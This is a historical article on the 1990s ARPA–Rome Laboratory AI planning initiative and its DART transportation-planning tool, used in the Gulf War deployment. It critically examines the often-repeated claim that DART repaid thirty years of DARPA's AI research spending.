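# The ARPA–Rome Laboratory Planning Initiative and the DART logistics tool

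## Planning a military deployment, and how the initiative began (1989–1990)

The ARPA–Rome Laboratory Knowledge-Based Planning and Scheduling Initiative (ARPI) was a 1990s research programme in which the US Department of Defense paid universities and companies to develop artificial intelligence (AI) software for planning military operations. Its sponsors were the department's advanced research agency (called ARPA from 1993 to 1996 and DARPA before and after) and Rome Laboratory, an Air Force laboratory in Rome, New York. The initiative's first product, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART), helped planners edit and test transportation plans during the build-up to the 1991 Gulf War. DART is famous for the claim that it repaid thirty years of government spending on AI research. How much it could have saved depends on how planners worked without it.

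A deployment carries troops, equipment and supplies from their home bases to where a commander plans to use them. The Defense Department learned how badly a deployment could go in the autumn of 1978, when its Nifty Nugget exercise simulated a sudden Warsaw Pact attack on NATO. Matthews and Holt, in *So Many, So Much, So Far, So Fast*, an official history of military transport in the Gulf War, recount that airlift staff at one point held 27 approved requests for a single unit, each naming a different destination. The United States also failed to get enough ammunition to its 400,000 troops in the theatre, and most of them "died" on paper within weeks. The department responded by creating a Joint Deployment Agency and then, in 1987, US Transportation Command (USTRANSCOM), which moves American forces by air, sea and land.

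### The database behind a plan

Planners started with a course of action, a candidate outline of the operation, and worked out which major forces it needed. They then added the support units that the combat units needed to keep going, and a flow of supplies to follow. They entered all of this in a database called the time-phased force deployment data, or TPFDD, which provides the detail of an operation plan.

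Each entry in a TPFDD is a movement requirement for a unit, a consignment of cargo or a group of passengers. It describes what has to move, including the properties of any cargo, and gives the ports and dates of the journey. Berliner, Thacker and McCormack (1992), in *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) Final Functional Description*, took about 7,000 movement requirements as a medium-sized case and 40,000 as a large one. The large one filled 26 megabytes, which is very little by present standards. The work was laborious because the entries were connected. A planner who made a brigade's move a week earlier also had to find and change the entries for whatever supported it.

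A TPFDD records what the commander wants to happen. Planners separately assess its transportation feasibility, meaning whether the available aircraft, ships and ports can deliver everything by the required dates. Suppose a plan sends 30,000 tons through one port in a week, but the port can unload only 3,000 tons a day. Only 21,000 tons get through that week, and the other 9,000 arrive late. Adding ships won't help unless a second port opens, and even then there may be a shortage of aircraft or inland road transport.

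With thousands of movements competing for the same ships and ports, nobody could do this calculation by hand, so planners relied on simulation models. Berliner and colleagues name four in common use, including the Rapid Intertheater Deployment Simulator (RAPIDSIM). The planner supplied the list of movements, the fleet and the ports, and the model simulated the deployment and recorded when each item would arrive. If too much arrived late, the planner changed the list or asked for more transport, and ran the model again.

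### Why one revision took days

The TPFDDs were stored in the Joint Operation Planning and Execution System (JOPES), which ran on the military's worldwide network of mainframe computers and linked its headquarters. Most of the simulation models were separate from JOPES, and how closely they were linked to it varied. According to Berliner and colleagues, days often passed between running a model and making a change based on its results. They wrote that creating or modifying a TPFDD could "often take longer than the crisis" it was meant for. Viewing and editing the data was slow and awkward, and people without long experience could hardly use the systems.

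Berliner and colleagues blamed the Defense Department's slow procurement for keeping four things from military planners: modern networked workstations with relational databases, open system standards that would let the military buy commercial software, graphical interfaces, and applications that ran on or near the planner's desk. Businesses and universities already had these in 1990, and none of them is artificial intelligence. So a good part of any improvement over the old system could have come from ordinary office computing of the period.

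Berliner worked for BBN, one of the companies that built DART, and may have been biased against the software it would replace. But the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute with no product to sell, reached a similar view when it studied the Army's part in the Gulf deployment. *Army Experiences with Deployment Planning in Operation Desert Shield* (Stucker and Kameny, 1993) describes the computer systems as unfriendly and overloaded, with too few safeguards for the databases.

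They also found a cause in the way planners practised. The military distinguished deliberate planning, the slow preparation of a detailed plan for a well-specified contingency, from crisis-action planning, which starts when something happens and has to produce a course of action and then orders in the time available. Before the Gulf crisis, American staffs had practised mainly with plans prepared well in advance. Nearly all exercises assumed a clearly defined threat, an obvious set of forces and few changes along the way, so few planners were proficient at working in real time. Faster tools would help them only if they also got used to abandoning a plan halfway through.

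### What AI researchers had to offer

Research on such problems had developed in two fields, AI planning and scheduling. Smith, Frank and Jónsson, in *Bridging the Gap Between Planning and Scheduling*, describe AI planning as the study of problems with many levels of choice between actions that interact in complicated ways. Scheduling deals with much larger problems in which there is little choice about what to do, and the difficulty is deciding the order in which to do it. In a deployment, choosing forces for a mission is a planning problem, and fitting tens of thousands of movements onto a limited fleet is a scheduling problem.

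Generative planning builds a plan from goals and descriptions of possible actions. Each description states what must be true before the action can happen and what the action changes. The program looks for an action that achieves a goal, then for actions that meet that action's conditions, and so on back to the present situation. For example, defending an airfield requires troops there, which requires aircraft to carry them, which requires somewhere for the aircraft to land. Wilkins and Desimone (1993), in *Applying an AI Planner to Military Operations Planning*, applied SIPE-2, a generative planner from the research institute SRI International, to the rapid development of courses of action.

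Such a program appealed to the military because it keeps a record of why each step is in the plan. BBN's *The Common Prototyping Environment* (1997), the company's final report on its work for the initiative, stresses the value of expanding many activities at once while tracking the dependencies between them, especially in timing. A known weakness of many planning programs of the day was that they assumed complete knowledge of the world and predictable effects for every action. Swartout's *DARPA Santa Cruz Workshop on Planning*, the report of an earlier meeting, records participants' point that the precise state of the world is usually unknowable in military settings, yet one cannot simply go ahead and hope to recover from blunders.

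Constraint-based scheduling assigns times and resources to tasks while respecting limits such as what a ship can carry, how much a port can unload and which unit must arrive before which. A simulation derives a schedule by playing events forward, whereas a constraint-based scheduler places activities directly on the timetable and moves them until the limits hold. Smith and Sycara (1994), in *Flexible Coordination in Resource-Constrained Domains*, adapted a scheduler of this type that Carnegie Mellon University researchers had developed for factories. They argued that it suited the way planners work, which is to draft a schedule, find what is wrong with it and repair that part. With a simulation, a planner could only adjust the inputs, run everything again and accept whatever else changed in the schedule, a result Smith and Sycara called "thrashing".

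Smith and Sycara illustrate the alternative with an imagined session at USTRANSCOM. A first schedule shows too many late arrivals, and the program traces most of them to a single port. The planner adds a second port and reschedules only the arrivals at the first. The remaining delays come from a shortage of ships in the second week. The planner lets the program vary the size of the fleet and learns that two more ships would put everything on time. A further trial shows that spare aircraft could take only half of the late cargo, so the planner looks for two commercial ships. Existing tools could estimate how late a given fleet would be, but typically could not work out what fleet would meet the required dates. The scenario described Smith and Sycara's goal, and they had built only part of it when their contract ended.

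Case-based reasoning solves a new problem by retrieving the solution to an old one and adapting it. *Case-Based Reasoning for Deployment Transportation Planning* (Hammond, 1994) describes a version in which the program searches its memory for a past plan that meets as many of the current goals as possible and avoids problems it has encountered before. It then changes the plan to meet the remaining goals. If the changed plan fails, the program identifies the cause, repairs the plan, and stores the repair with a warning so that it can avoid the same failure later.

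Hammond argued for using this method on deployments because large plans resemble earlier ones in broad outline but differ radically in detail. The resemblance favours the method, and human planners wanted to reuse old work. Stucker and Kameny listed the use of data from existing plans among the crucial capabilities missing from the military's systems. The differences in detail make reuse hard. Stucker and Kameny also expected most future crises to need either a new plan or drastic changes to a dated one, in which case the method's success depends almost entirely on how well the program adapts the plans it finds.

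### From a workshop to a programme

BBN traces the initiative to a workshop that DARPA sponsored in December 1989. Participants considered how AI planning could help with transportation and identified basic research problems that hindered its use in a crisis. The programme started in January 1990, and BBN and two other companies, ISX and Ascent Technology, began work on DART soon afterwards. In April DARPA issued a public call for research proposals. Contracts followed over the next ten months. Carnegie Mellon's took effect on 28 September 1990, BBN's contract for shared software and data on 5 December, and the University of Chicago's, for Hammond's work, on 4 February 1991. That month BBN and ISX organised a kickoff meeting for the whole initiative.

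Two government officials, Stephen Cross and Northrup Fowler, stand out in the early documents. Cross, an Air Force major at DARPA, wrote *A Proposed Initiative in Crisis Action Planning*, dated 18 May 1990, which Berliner and colleagues list first among the papers that started DART. Fowler was his counterpart at Rome Laboratory, where he also supervised individual contracts, including Hammond's. If the initiative had begun in January, it is a little odd that Cross was still "proposing" it in May. The programme probably took shape over several months, with some of the work starting before the paperwork was complete.

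Sources disagree about when the initiative began. *The ARPA-Rome Knowledge-Based Planning and Scheduling Initiative*, a 1995 overview by Fowler, Cross and Chris Owens, dates its formation to 1990 in the abstract. The overview in *Advanced Planning Technology* (1996), a volume of papers from the initiative, gives 1989 as the year the two agencies began sponsoring it. Nobody seems to have explained the difference, but BBN's chronology suggests that the earlier date counts from the December workshop and the later one from the start of work the following month.

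The 1996 overview names the development of a new generation of AI planning and scheduling technology as the main purpose, and the demonstration of real improvements in military operations as an "equally important secondary goal". The phrase is awkward, but it describes the compromise fairly. Researchers wanted general methods, and the military wanted working software. To hold the two together, the sponsors arranged the work in three tiers, which BBN sets out as follows:

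| Tier | Work | Examples of participants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Basic research on planning and reasoning | Universities of Chicago, Edinburgh, Maryland and Rochester; MIT; Brown |
| 2 | Turning research into sturdier software and joining the pieces in experiments | SRI, General Electric, Honeywell, Rockwell |
| 3 | Large demonstrations and prototypes for military users | BBN, ISX, Ascent, with advice from USTRANSCOM |

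Each Tier 2 laboratory was to develop Tier 1 research until it could be used on a military problem. In 1991 a working group drew up a timetable. The group envisaged a single program planning offline for a static situation in 1992, planning that could keep up with changing and uncertain conditions in 1994, and many programs in different places that could delegate and negotiate in 1996. Military transportation was the test problem for the first three or four years, and then the demonstrations turned to air campaign planning.

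In *Smart Planning*, the preface to the same volume, Austin Tate of the University of Edinburgh divides the initiative into three phases running from 1989 to 1998 and puts the research funds committed to them at about $66 million, or roughly $7 million a year (Tate 1996). The third phase was still under way when he wrote, so the sponsors may have ended up spending a different amount.

DART, which was part of Tier 3, did not follow the initiative's plan for ideas to move up from Tier 1 to the military user. Its developers installed a first version at USTRANSCOM in August 1990, several weeks before Carnegie Mellon's research contract took effect and about six months before the kickoff meeting. Any AI it contained therefore had to come from work that predated the initiative's own research programme.

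## DART and the Gulf War deployment (1990–1991)

DART began as a demonstration to show USTRANSCOM quickly what knowledge-based software could do for transportation planning. BBN held the contract and worked with ISX and Ascent Technology. SRA, a computer systems company, wrote the test reports and user manuals, and MITRE, a non-profit that does technical work for the government, helped write the functional description. MITRE and Carnegie Mellon also built their own scheduling demonstrations.

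According to BBN, the team finished installing basic support software at USTRANSCOM in May 1990. It demonstrated DART's concepts on 25 July and 3 August, and installed the first version in the command's planning directorate on 13–17 August. Iraq had invaded Kuwait on 2 August, and the American deployment had begun on 7 August. Shortly after the installation, the team turned to supporting Desert Shield.

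The developers worked intensively through the autumn on several critical needs that the planning directorate had identified. According to Berliner and colleagues, USTRANSCOM issued a concept of operations on 30 October and a functional specification on 10 November, and SRA completed its first test report and user manual on 16 November. President Bush announced on 8 November that more troops would go to the Gulf, including two heavy armoured divisions from Germany. That month USTRANSCOM sent a prototype to US European Command, which had to move the forces from Germany.

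Sara Hedberg instead wrote, in a 2002 article on DART for the magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, that the idea arose as Desert Shield began and that the team built the system in ten weeks. BBN's dates are better documented, since they are precise to the day and fit with Cross's written proposal of May 1990, though BBN published them only in 1997. Matthews and Holt, who worked from USTRANSCOM's archives, also write that the command "accelerated" DART's development, which implies that the project already existed. Ten weeks may still be about right for the wartime version, since counting back from the manual of 16 November gives a start in early September, three weeks after the first installation.

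### Working through a plan

Berliner and colleagues describe DART as it stood in December 1992, after several new releases, so the wartime version probably did less. The planner first copied a TPFDD from the mainframe, often on magnetic tape, into a commercial Oracle database on a Sun workstation. The planner then used menus and a mouse to retrieve the movements that needed attention, such as every unit due to fly from a certain port before a certain day. DART translated each request into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. About 30 ready-made searches checked for common mistakes, such as dates in the wrong order, journeys that started and ended at the same port, and cargo marked for air transport that no aircraft could carry.

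DART displayed the results as a timeline, with a row for each movement and a column for each day. Coloured symbols marked when a unit would be ready to leave, reach its port and arrive overseas. A blue line between two symbols meant travel by air, and a green line meant travel by sea. Planners could click on a symbol to change a date or port for one movement or for everything retrieved, so a single command could delay hundreds of movements by a week. They could also group movements into force modules, such as a brigade and its supporting units, and copy them from one plan to another. DART logged each change so the planner could undo it. It also displayed the plan's places and routes on a map.

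The planner then entered how many aircraft and ships of each type would be available and when, along with their speeds and capacities. The planner also entered how much cargo each port could handle in a day and whether the Suez and Panama canals were open. To simplify the calculation, DART could treat several ports as one. Before anyone ran a simulation, the planner could spot a clearly unworkable plan from a quick graph comparing each day's requirements with the fleet's capacity.

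The wartime system ran its simulations on RAPIDSIM, which had been used mainly by the Joint Staff in Washington. RAPIDSIM scheduled movements roughly in order of their deadlines. It put as much of each load as it could on whichever suitable ship or aircraft would arrive soonest, and continued until it had delivered everything or reached the last day of the simulation. Because it scheduled movements one at a time, an early choice could use up a ship that a later movement needed more.

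The 1992 version also offered the Prototype Feasibility Estimator (PFE), a simulation written in Lisp, the programming language AI researchers then favoured. BBN and Carnegie Mellon built it in November and December 1990 from the core of the university's demonstration. They intended it as a research tool and designed it to produce results close to RAPIDSIM's. PFE advanced one day at a time and followed fixed rules for dispatching loads. With one typical setting, a ship that had just started loading sailed only if it was at least 98% full. The threshold fell to 75% after two days and 25% on the fifth day, and after ten days the ship sailed with any cargo on board.

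When a simulation finished, DART drew graphs comparing what should have arrived by each day with what had arrived in the simulation. Another graph plotted every movement as a dot, with its deadline on one axis and its simulated arrival on the other. A diagonal line marked arrivals exactly on time, so the planner could pick out the late ones. The planner could also click on a dot to see its cargo. The planner then changed the plan or the fleet, ran the simulation again and compared the results. Once satisfied, the planner could send only the changes back to the mainframe.

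In an invented example, a plan requires 3,000 tons of cargo to arrive by air within ten days. There are 20 aircraft, each carrying 25 tons on a four-day round trip. Together they carry 500 tons every four days, an average of 125 tons a day, so they deliver 1,250 tons in time and leave 1,750 tons undelivered. Delivering all the cargo would take 24 days with the same aircraft, or 48 aircraft to meet the original deadline.

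If there are no more aircraft, the planner can retrieve the least urgent 1,750 tons and switch them all to ships. But ships from the United States would also be late. The *Capella*, a fast cargo ship and the first to sail for Desert Shield, left Savannah on 13 August and reached Saudi Arabia on 27 August. So unless the cargo is already on a ship near the Gulf, the planner must also give it a later date. The planner then runs the simulation again to check whether the ships and the unloading port can meet the new date.

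Berliner and colleagues describe RAPIDSIM's output as a "gross estimation" of feasibility. They were unsure what some of the settings did, and they note that the box for an aircraft's average flying time per 24 hours seemed to accept numbers above 24.

### How much of DART was AI

DART combined several kinds of software:

| Part of DART | Technology |
| --- | --- |
| Storing, finding and checking movements | Commercial relational database and SQL queries |
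| Timelines, maps and graphs | Graphical interface, built partly with Lisp tools |
| RAPIDSIM | Conventional simulation |
| PFE | Simulation with dispatching rules, written in Lisp and derived from university research |
| Creating a full plan from a list of major forces | Rule-based program, not yet part of DART in December 1992 |

The missing program in the last row is the closest to AI planning. It was meant to take a schedule for the major forces and work out the detailed movements, including those of supporting units and supplies. During the war, human planners still had to create or adapt the plans that DART helped them edit. RAPIDSIM was not a constraint-based scheduler, so people decided what to change after each run.

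AI research contributed more indirectly through its programming tools. Lisp and its graphical tools suited a project whose requirements changed from week to week, and the developers relied on building prototypes quickly and revising them with users. That may have been very useful in the autumn of 1990. But maps and simulations are not AI simply because they are written in Lisp, and most of what planners gained from DART was access to their own data on a modern workstation.

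The functional description doesn't support the claim, often made in later accounts, that DART used "intelligent agents", meaning programs that pursue goals with some independence. In it, DART retrieves records when a planner asks for them and runs a simulation when a planner selects one. The feature closest to independent action let PFE pass recommended changes to the plan editor, but a person still had to start the update. Berliner and colleagues write that DART "exploits intelligent systems technologies", but the abilities they list are examining a plan graphically, asking what-if questions, finding errors and making changes. "Agent" better fits some of the initiative's later experiments. BBN uses the term for a program, demonstrated in 1992, that answered queries from other programs over a network.

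### How planning went during Desert Shield

The military began the deployment without a usable plan. In July 1990 US Central Command, which was responsible for the Gulf region, had tested a draft plan for defending Saudi Arabia against Iraq. Matthews and Holt report that USTRANSCOM's planners judged the draft "not transportation feasible". The draft assumed 30 days of warning, but there was almost none in August. Its TPFDD included equipment that the forces had retired years earlier and units that no longer existed.

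JOPES, the mainframe system that should have helped planners replace this data, gridlocked just as the deployment was starting. It was new, and nobody had used it in a real crisis. On 10 August Strategic Air Command asked to submit its airlift requests by ordinary message instead, because the system had locked out its operators.

Commanders also kept changing their minds while nobody knew whether Iraq would attack. Between 13 and 16 August the 82nd Airborne Division fell from first to twentieth in priority, and on one day that week Central Command changed its airlift priorities seven times. In the first three days of September the 101st Airborne Division cancelled 53 flights. Transport aircraft arrived at bases where nobody knew why they had come, and two airliners once flew to South Carolina to collect passengers when there were only enough for one.

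The 82nd Airborne kept adding to what it wanted to take. General Hansford Johnson, who commanded USTRANSCOM, joked that the sign its first brigade had finished moving would be the local chamber of commerce turning up to load. For a while the military gave up on scheduling individual loads. It sent one transport aircraft an hour to each of a few main bases, loaded whoever and whatever was there, and updated the database later.

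Planners regained some control in the second half of August, before the development work that turned DART into a wartime tool. USTRANSCOM sent specialists to other headquarters to help them use JOPES, and Central Command began freezing the TPFDD every day so that other users could not keep changing it. The system was working again by 24 August. Matthews and Holt do not credit DART with any part in this recovery.

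They attribute much of the trouble to poor training and to USTRANSCOM's lack of authority in peacetime, when it could not make other commands use JOPES. DART could have made it easier to revise the plan after each change of priority, but it could do little about people who ignored the plan, because a simulation cannot account for passengers nobody has entered in the database. Many people were still ignoring the plan near the end. In February 1991 General Norman Schwarzkopf, the commander in the Gulf, complained that 71,800 people had joined the force in a month and that about 14,000 of them were not in the TPFDD.

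### What DART contributed

Matthews and Holt's book runs to more than 300 pages, but its index lists DART on only one, where a short passage describes it favourably. Matthews and Holt write that European Command used the prototype to revise the TPFDD and develop courses of action for the second phase of the deployment, which brought the additional forces Bush had announced in November. USTRANSCOM was pleased enough that it planned to use DART to bring the forces home and wanted it for other major commands.

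If planning was faster in the second phase, DART was only one of the reasons. In the same passage, Matthews and Holt write that DART included elements of a future version of JOPES. They may mean work by SRA, which had already written up two JOPES prototypes in March 1990, one of them for transportation analysis. They also report that USTRANSCOM rushed a second program into service, the Flow and Analysis System for TRANSCOM, which calculated transport needs and estimated arrival dates within two to four hours.

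No source gives the share of the deployment that planners handled with DART. BBN says only that DART assisted with "portions" of the operation. USTRANSCOM moved about 503,000 people and 3.6 million tons of dry cargo between August 1990 and March 1991, and Matthews and Holt's monthly figures show that about 60% of both travelled from December onwards. Berliner and colleagues date DART's operational use to the winter, so it could have affected at most roughly 60% of the deployment. The true share was probably much lower, because only some of the second-phase forces came from Europe and USTRANSCOM had other tools for planning the rest.

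The best-known figure for DART's effect comes from BBN, which wrote that the workstations at USTRANSCOM were credited with cutting routine plan analysis from three days to one.

It does not say who made the estimate, how many plans it covered or which steps counted as analysis, and BBN was judging its own product. Berliner and colleagues make a larger claim, that the time between running a simulation and acting on its results fell from days to minutes. Both could be true, since a full analysis takes several runs, and planners also need time to load the data and decide what to change. The functional description also sets targets of refining 30 days of a 7,000-movement plan within six hours and analysing three courses of action within two. These were requirements for the software, and Berliner and colleagues don't report whether anyone met them in the war.

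A reduction from three days to one is plausible, given how slow the older systems were. It does not mean that troops reached the Gulf two days sooner, because faster analysis did not shorten the wait for ships. The saving mattered most when planners had to revise a plan repeatedly against a deadline. European Command's planners were in that position in November, with 68 days between Bush's announcement and 15 January, when the forces were supposed to be in place. Ten successive revisions would have taken 30 of those days at the old speed and ten at the new one.

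## The claim that DART repaid thirty years of AI research (1991 to the present)

The claim that made DART famous is about money, unlike BBN's figure, which is about time. It seems to have first appeared in print in August 1994, three years after the war, in the US Commerce Department's *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry*, a study Congress had required on whether the country was keeping its lead in AI. The department wrote that DART alone had "reportedly more than offset all the money" ARPA had put into AI research in the previous thirty years.

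"Reportedly" suggests that the department was repeating something it had heard. It didn't name a source or give a sum. According to *US Commerce Department assesses the US artificial intelligence sector* (Charles, 1995), one of the department's offices compiled the study from surveys of the public and private sectors, so the claim may have come from a survey response.

Just before making the claim, the department wrote that the developers built DART to schedule the transport of all American personnel and materials from Europe to Saudi Arabia. That is wrong, since much of the force came from the United States and DART was only one of several tools. The department also gave no figure for DART's savings, which is odd because it gave one for a much smaller success, a program that saved the Reuters news agency about $1.25 million a year by indexing its stories. It wrote that the best AI systems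 saved their owners "millions of dollars a year", but DART would have had to save at least several hundred million for the claim to be true.

The department was also making a case for funding. It warned that defence cuts were shrinking basic AI research and that companies would not replace the money. A program that had paid for the whole field strongly supported that case. A month later, *A Report to ARPA on Twenty-First Century Intelligent Systems* (1994), by a committee of researchers for the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, made a similar case more carefully. It credited AI research with "major contributions" to DART but gave no savings figure. Stephen Cross, who had proposed the work that led to DART, attended as an observer for ARPA, and the report would have been an obvious place to use a savings figure if he had known of one.

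### How the wording changed

Tate cited the Commerce study in his 1996 preface but made its claim stronger. He left out "reportedly" and wrote that DART had paid back all US government investment in AI over thirty years, where the study had referred only to ARPA's. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of federal support for computing, the federal government spent $1,046 million on AI research in 1984–1988, of which DARPA provided $735 million. For those years, Tate's wording raises the amount DART had to repay by about 40%. He was probably paraphrasing loosely.

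Hedberg (2002), in *DART*, credited the claim to Victor Reis, DARPA's director in 1990–1991, and wrote that the payback had taken only a few months. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig repeated the claim in the 2010 edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard university textbook, and attributed it to DARPA itself, without mentioning that it had started as hearsay.

The claim still circulates. In March 2026, Wikipedia's article *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool* dated DART's arrival to 1991 and said it had offset thirty years of DARPA's AI funding "by 1995". The first date is a year late, and the second implies that the offset took about four years, whereas Hedberg gave a few months.

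No published statement by Reis from the time of the war has turned up. He left the directorship in late November 1991, nine months after the fighting stopped, so if he made the claim as director, he had little time for a proper audit. He had a reason to welcome the claim. In a 2007 interview with DARPA, he recalled asking a general at the Pentagon what the agency should work on now that the Cold War was ending. The general told him to stop inventing wonderful weapons and find ways to cut costs.

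In the same interview, Reis described what DARPA did for the Gulf War but did not mention DART. He talked about a computer reconstruction of a tank battle and infrared beacons that the agency designed and produced in ten days after an American missile hit an American vehicle. He also mentioned stealth technology and J-STARS, an airborne radar system, which he credited to work under earlier administrations.

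The omission is a little surprising, because Reis named the agency's response to the war among the things he was proudest of, and a program that had repaid thirty years of research would have been a stronger example than the beacons. But computing was the field he had known least about when he arrived, and he recalled approving projects after reading only the front page of the paperwork. He could easily have repeated a claim from his staff in 1991 and forgotten it by 2007. The interview therefore doesn't support Hedberg's attribution, but it doesn't show that she was wrong either.

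### What DARPA had spent on AI

Nobody seems to have published a thirty-year total for DARPA's AI spending, so any figure is an estimate. The best records are for 1984–1988, the years the $735 million covers. About $435 million of that went to Strategic Computing, assuming that all the programme's money in the federal totals was DARPA's. The programme, announced in 1983, paid for fast computers and microelectronics as well as AI. The National Research Council warns that budget categories for such programmes were somewhat arbitrary, so there is a case for leaving the Strategic Computing money out.

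The Commerce assessment puts the Defense Department's spending on AI research at $125 million a year from 1989 to 1994. If all of it was DARPA's, that adds $250 million for 1989 and 1990. But according to the earlier records, DARPA alone spent $187 million in 1988. Either spending fell sharply or, more likely, the two sources counted different things.

Only partial figures survive for DARPA's AI spending before 1984. DARPA began funding AI on a large scale after it set up its computing office in 1962. In the 1960s AI received about a third of the $2.3 million a year that went to Project MAC, a computing project at MIT. In the 1970s DARPA committed $3 million a year for five years to speech recognition. By 1984 its AI spending outside Strategic Computing had reached about $29 million a year.

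If spending averaged $10 million a year from 1962 to 1983, it came to $220 million. At the 1984 rate, those 22 years would come to $630 million, which is almost certainly too high because the field was tiny in the early 1960s. The total to 1990 is then about $0.8 billion without Strategic Computing and $1.2–1.6 billion with it.

Ignoring inflation in these sums favours the claim. A dollar in 1965 bought about as much as four dollars in 1991, so a fair repayment would have to be larger. The Commerce Department's thirty-year period also ran to 1994, which adds as much as another $500 million.

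### What DART would have had to save

USTRANSCOM calculated that transport for Desert Shield and Desert Storm had cost $4.58 billion by the end of March 1991. According to Matthews and Holt, this covered fuel, labour, contracts, transport within the theatre and the activation of reserve ships. The command separately recorded $146 million worth of flights and shipping donated by other countries, and Saudi Arabia supplied free fuel.

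About $1.12 billion of the total came before November 1990, when European Command received its DART prototype. The other $3.45 billion is a better measure of what DART could have influenced. It is still too high, because it includes the first three weeks of bringing the forces home and movements that planners handled with other tools.

The last two columns of the table give the break-even point, meaning how much more the transport would have had to cost without DART.

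| DARPA's AI spending to 1990 | Total | Extra cost, whole operation | Extra cost, November onwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without Strategic Computing, $10 million a year before 1984 | $0.77 billion | 17% | 22% |
| With Strategic Computing, $10 million a year before 1984 | $1.2 billion | 26% | 35% |
| With Strategic Computing, $29 million a year before 1984 | $1.6 billion | 35% | 47% |

The middle row is probably closest to what people meant by the claim, since Strategic Computing was DARPA's best-known AI programme. If planners used DART for half of the transport from November onwards, that half would have had to cost 70% more without DART for the claim to hold.

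Very little of the $1.2 billion could have come from saving planners' time. At $100,000 a year per planner, a high figure for 1991, that sum would pay for 12,000 years of work. So DART would have had to cut the cost of transport itself, by avoiding wasted flights or keeping ships from standing idle.

The donated transport gives a rough price for both. Allied governments valued their 200 flights at about $370,000 each, so DART would have had to eliminate some 3,300 flights. At the peak of the deployment, up to 127 aircraft landed in the region each day, so 3,300 flights equal 26 days of peak traffic. The donated ships were worth about $48,000 a day each. At that price, the 217 ships that were loading, unloading or at sea on 31 December cost about $10 million a day in total. DART would have had to save that whole fleet 116 days of waiting, more than the 68 days available for the second phase.

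### The best case for the claim

The claim is more plausible if DART prevented a failure. By the end of the deployment, transport cost $29 million a day, or $903 million in January 1991. A plan that overloaded a port in December might have separated tanks from their crews, with too little time to reunite them before the January deadline.

If the build-up had taken six weeks longer without DART, and transport costs had continued at January's rate throughout, the extra cost would have been about $1.2 billion. Keeping several hundred thousand troops waiting in the desert would have cost a great deal more, and a long enough delay might have changed the war. On this view, the payback could have come within a few months, as Hedberg wrote, and the claim would not depend on identifying 3,300 unnecessary flights.

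That argument is coherent, but it needs evidence that the deployment would have been six weeks late. None of the accounts of DART's wartime use describes a plan that would have failed if nobody had tested it with DART. A delay also wouldn't have added $29 million a day, because much of the spending would have just come later. Shipping a tank across the Atlantic costs about as much in February as in December.

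Crediting one tool with the success of a whole operation is also a problem, because the deployment depended on reserve ship crews, chartered airliners and Saudi ports as well as software. If losing any one of these would have caused a six-week delay, each could be credited with saving the same $1.2 billion. Added together, such savings would soon exceed the cost of the deployment.

### What is missing

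The main gap is that neither the Commerce Department nor Tate gave a calculation, and none seems to have appeared since. USTRANSCOM kept detailed accounts. Its record of donations lists even a single Kuwaiti flight worth $260,646. Matthews and Holt reproduce its costs by month and by command, but give no figure for money saved by DART. Perhaps someone at DARPA or USTRANSCOM made a rough estimate in 1991 that appeared only in a briefing, which would explain both the confidence of the claim and the lack of a source.

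Without DART, planners would still have had RAPIDSIM and USTRANSCOM's other new tool for estimating arrival dates. A proper calculation would also have to compare the cost of the plans they made with DART to the cost of the plans they would have made with those tools. Measuring the difference would have meant giving the same deployment to two groups of planners, one with DART and one without, and comparing the cost of their plans. Nobody appears to have tried this, during the war or afterwards.

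DART also couldn't have prevented much of the waste. Central Command estimated it had to open about 40% of the containers arriving at Dhahran because the paperwork didn't show what was in them or where they were going. Customers tired of waiting ordered the same goods again, which added to the traffic. USTRANSCOM thought six container ships could do the work of 18 conventional cargo ships, but it failed to persuade the Army to put most of its ammunition and equipment in containers. The backlog of air cargo in the United States peaked at nearly 10,300 tons on 23 December, well after European Command had its prototype. Better plans could have reduced some of this congestion, but they would not have corrected the mislabelling or overcome the Army's reluctance to use containers.

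Finally, it is unclear how much of any saving was due to AI research. DART was mostly conventional software, and the clearest contribution from AI was the Lisp programming language. John McCarthy began developing Lisp in 1958, before DARPA was funding AI on any scale, though the agency later supported many of the people who improved it. DART's workstations came from Sun, whose machines helped destroy the market for the specialised Lisp computers that AI researchers had developed. DARPA's wider computing research may deserve some credit for such hardware, but that research was not part of the agency's spending on AI.

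If AI research deserves half the credit for DART, the tool would have had to save $2.4 billion, more than half the cost of the entire transport operation, to repay $1.2 billion. AI research probably deserves less than half, because the software could not yet build a plan.

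## The research after DART and what reached military use (1991 to the present)

The initiative's second demonstration was meant to fill that gap. SRI built SOCAP (System for Operations Crisis Action Planning) on top of its generative planner, SIPE-2, to help operations staff draft a course of action. A second program turned the draft into a TPFDD, and DART tested whether the available transport could carry it out. SRI, BBN and ISX spent most of 1991 joining the three programs and showed the result at Central Command and the Pentagon in early 1992. BBN gives both January and February as the date of the Central Command demonstration.

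### From a goal to a tested plan

The scenario, taken from a course at the Armed Forces Staff College, was a small, mainly defensive operation to protect a country's territory. SOCAP started from the enemy threats, the terrain, the forces available and constraints such as which countries would allow overflights. SIPE-2 then broke each general goal into steps, and those steps into more detailed ones. It drew these steps from a library of "operators", in which SRI had recorded ways of carrying out each kind of military task.

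SRI's final report on the project, *Decision Support for Transportation Planning in Joint COA Development* (Bienkowski 1996), describes five levels of planning. At the first, the user chose a type of mission, such as a show of force or a full defence. At the second, SOCAP added a goal for each enemy threat, and the user chose how to counter it, with which unit and where. The third level added the movements that would bring those units to the country, and the last two added stopovers, onward movements and travel times.

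If the enemy had an armoured brigade on the coast road and an infantry brigade in the hills, SOCAP would create a goal for each. The user might assign a tank unit to the first and light infantry to the second. If the infantry brigade then withdrew, the user could delete the second goal, and SOCAP would work out and highlight what else had to change. A TPFDD could not support this, because it lists movements without the reasons for them.

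SOCAP's output named only the major units, so BBN and ISX wrote the second program, the Force Module Expanded Requirements Generator (FMERG), to fill in the rest. FMERG looked up each unit in a library of about 35 standard force packages, listed the component units and their home bases, and used rules to add support troops and supplies. DART then simulated the deployment with PFE, which the team had extended to report transport problems to SOCAP so the user could revise the plan. BBN called FMERG a "placeholder" for more sophisticated tools.

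Bienkowski writes that the demonstrations showed the "feasibility (but not the operational effectiveness)" of using SOCAP for large plans. That seems right, because the programs ran from a goal to a feasibility test, but only on one scenario whose details SRI had encoded in advance. Nobody appears to have compared SOCAP's plans with those of staff officers given the same problem.

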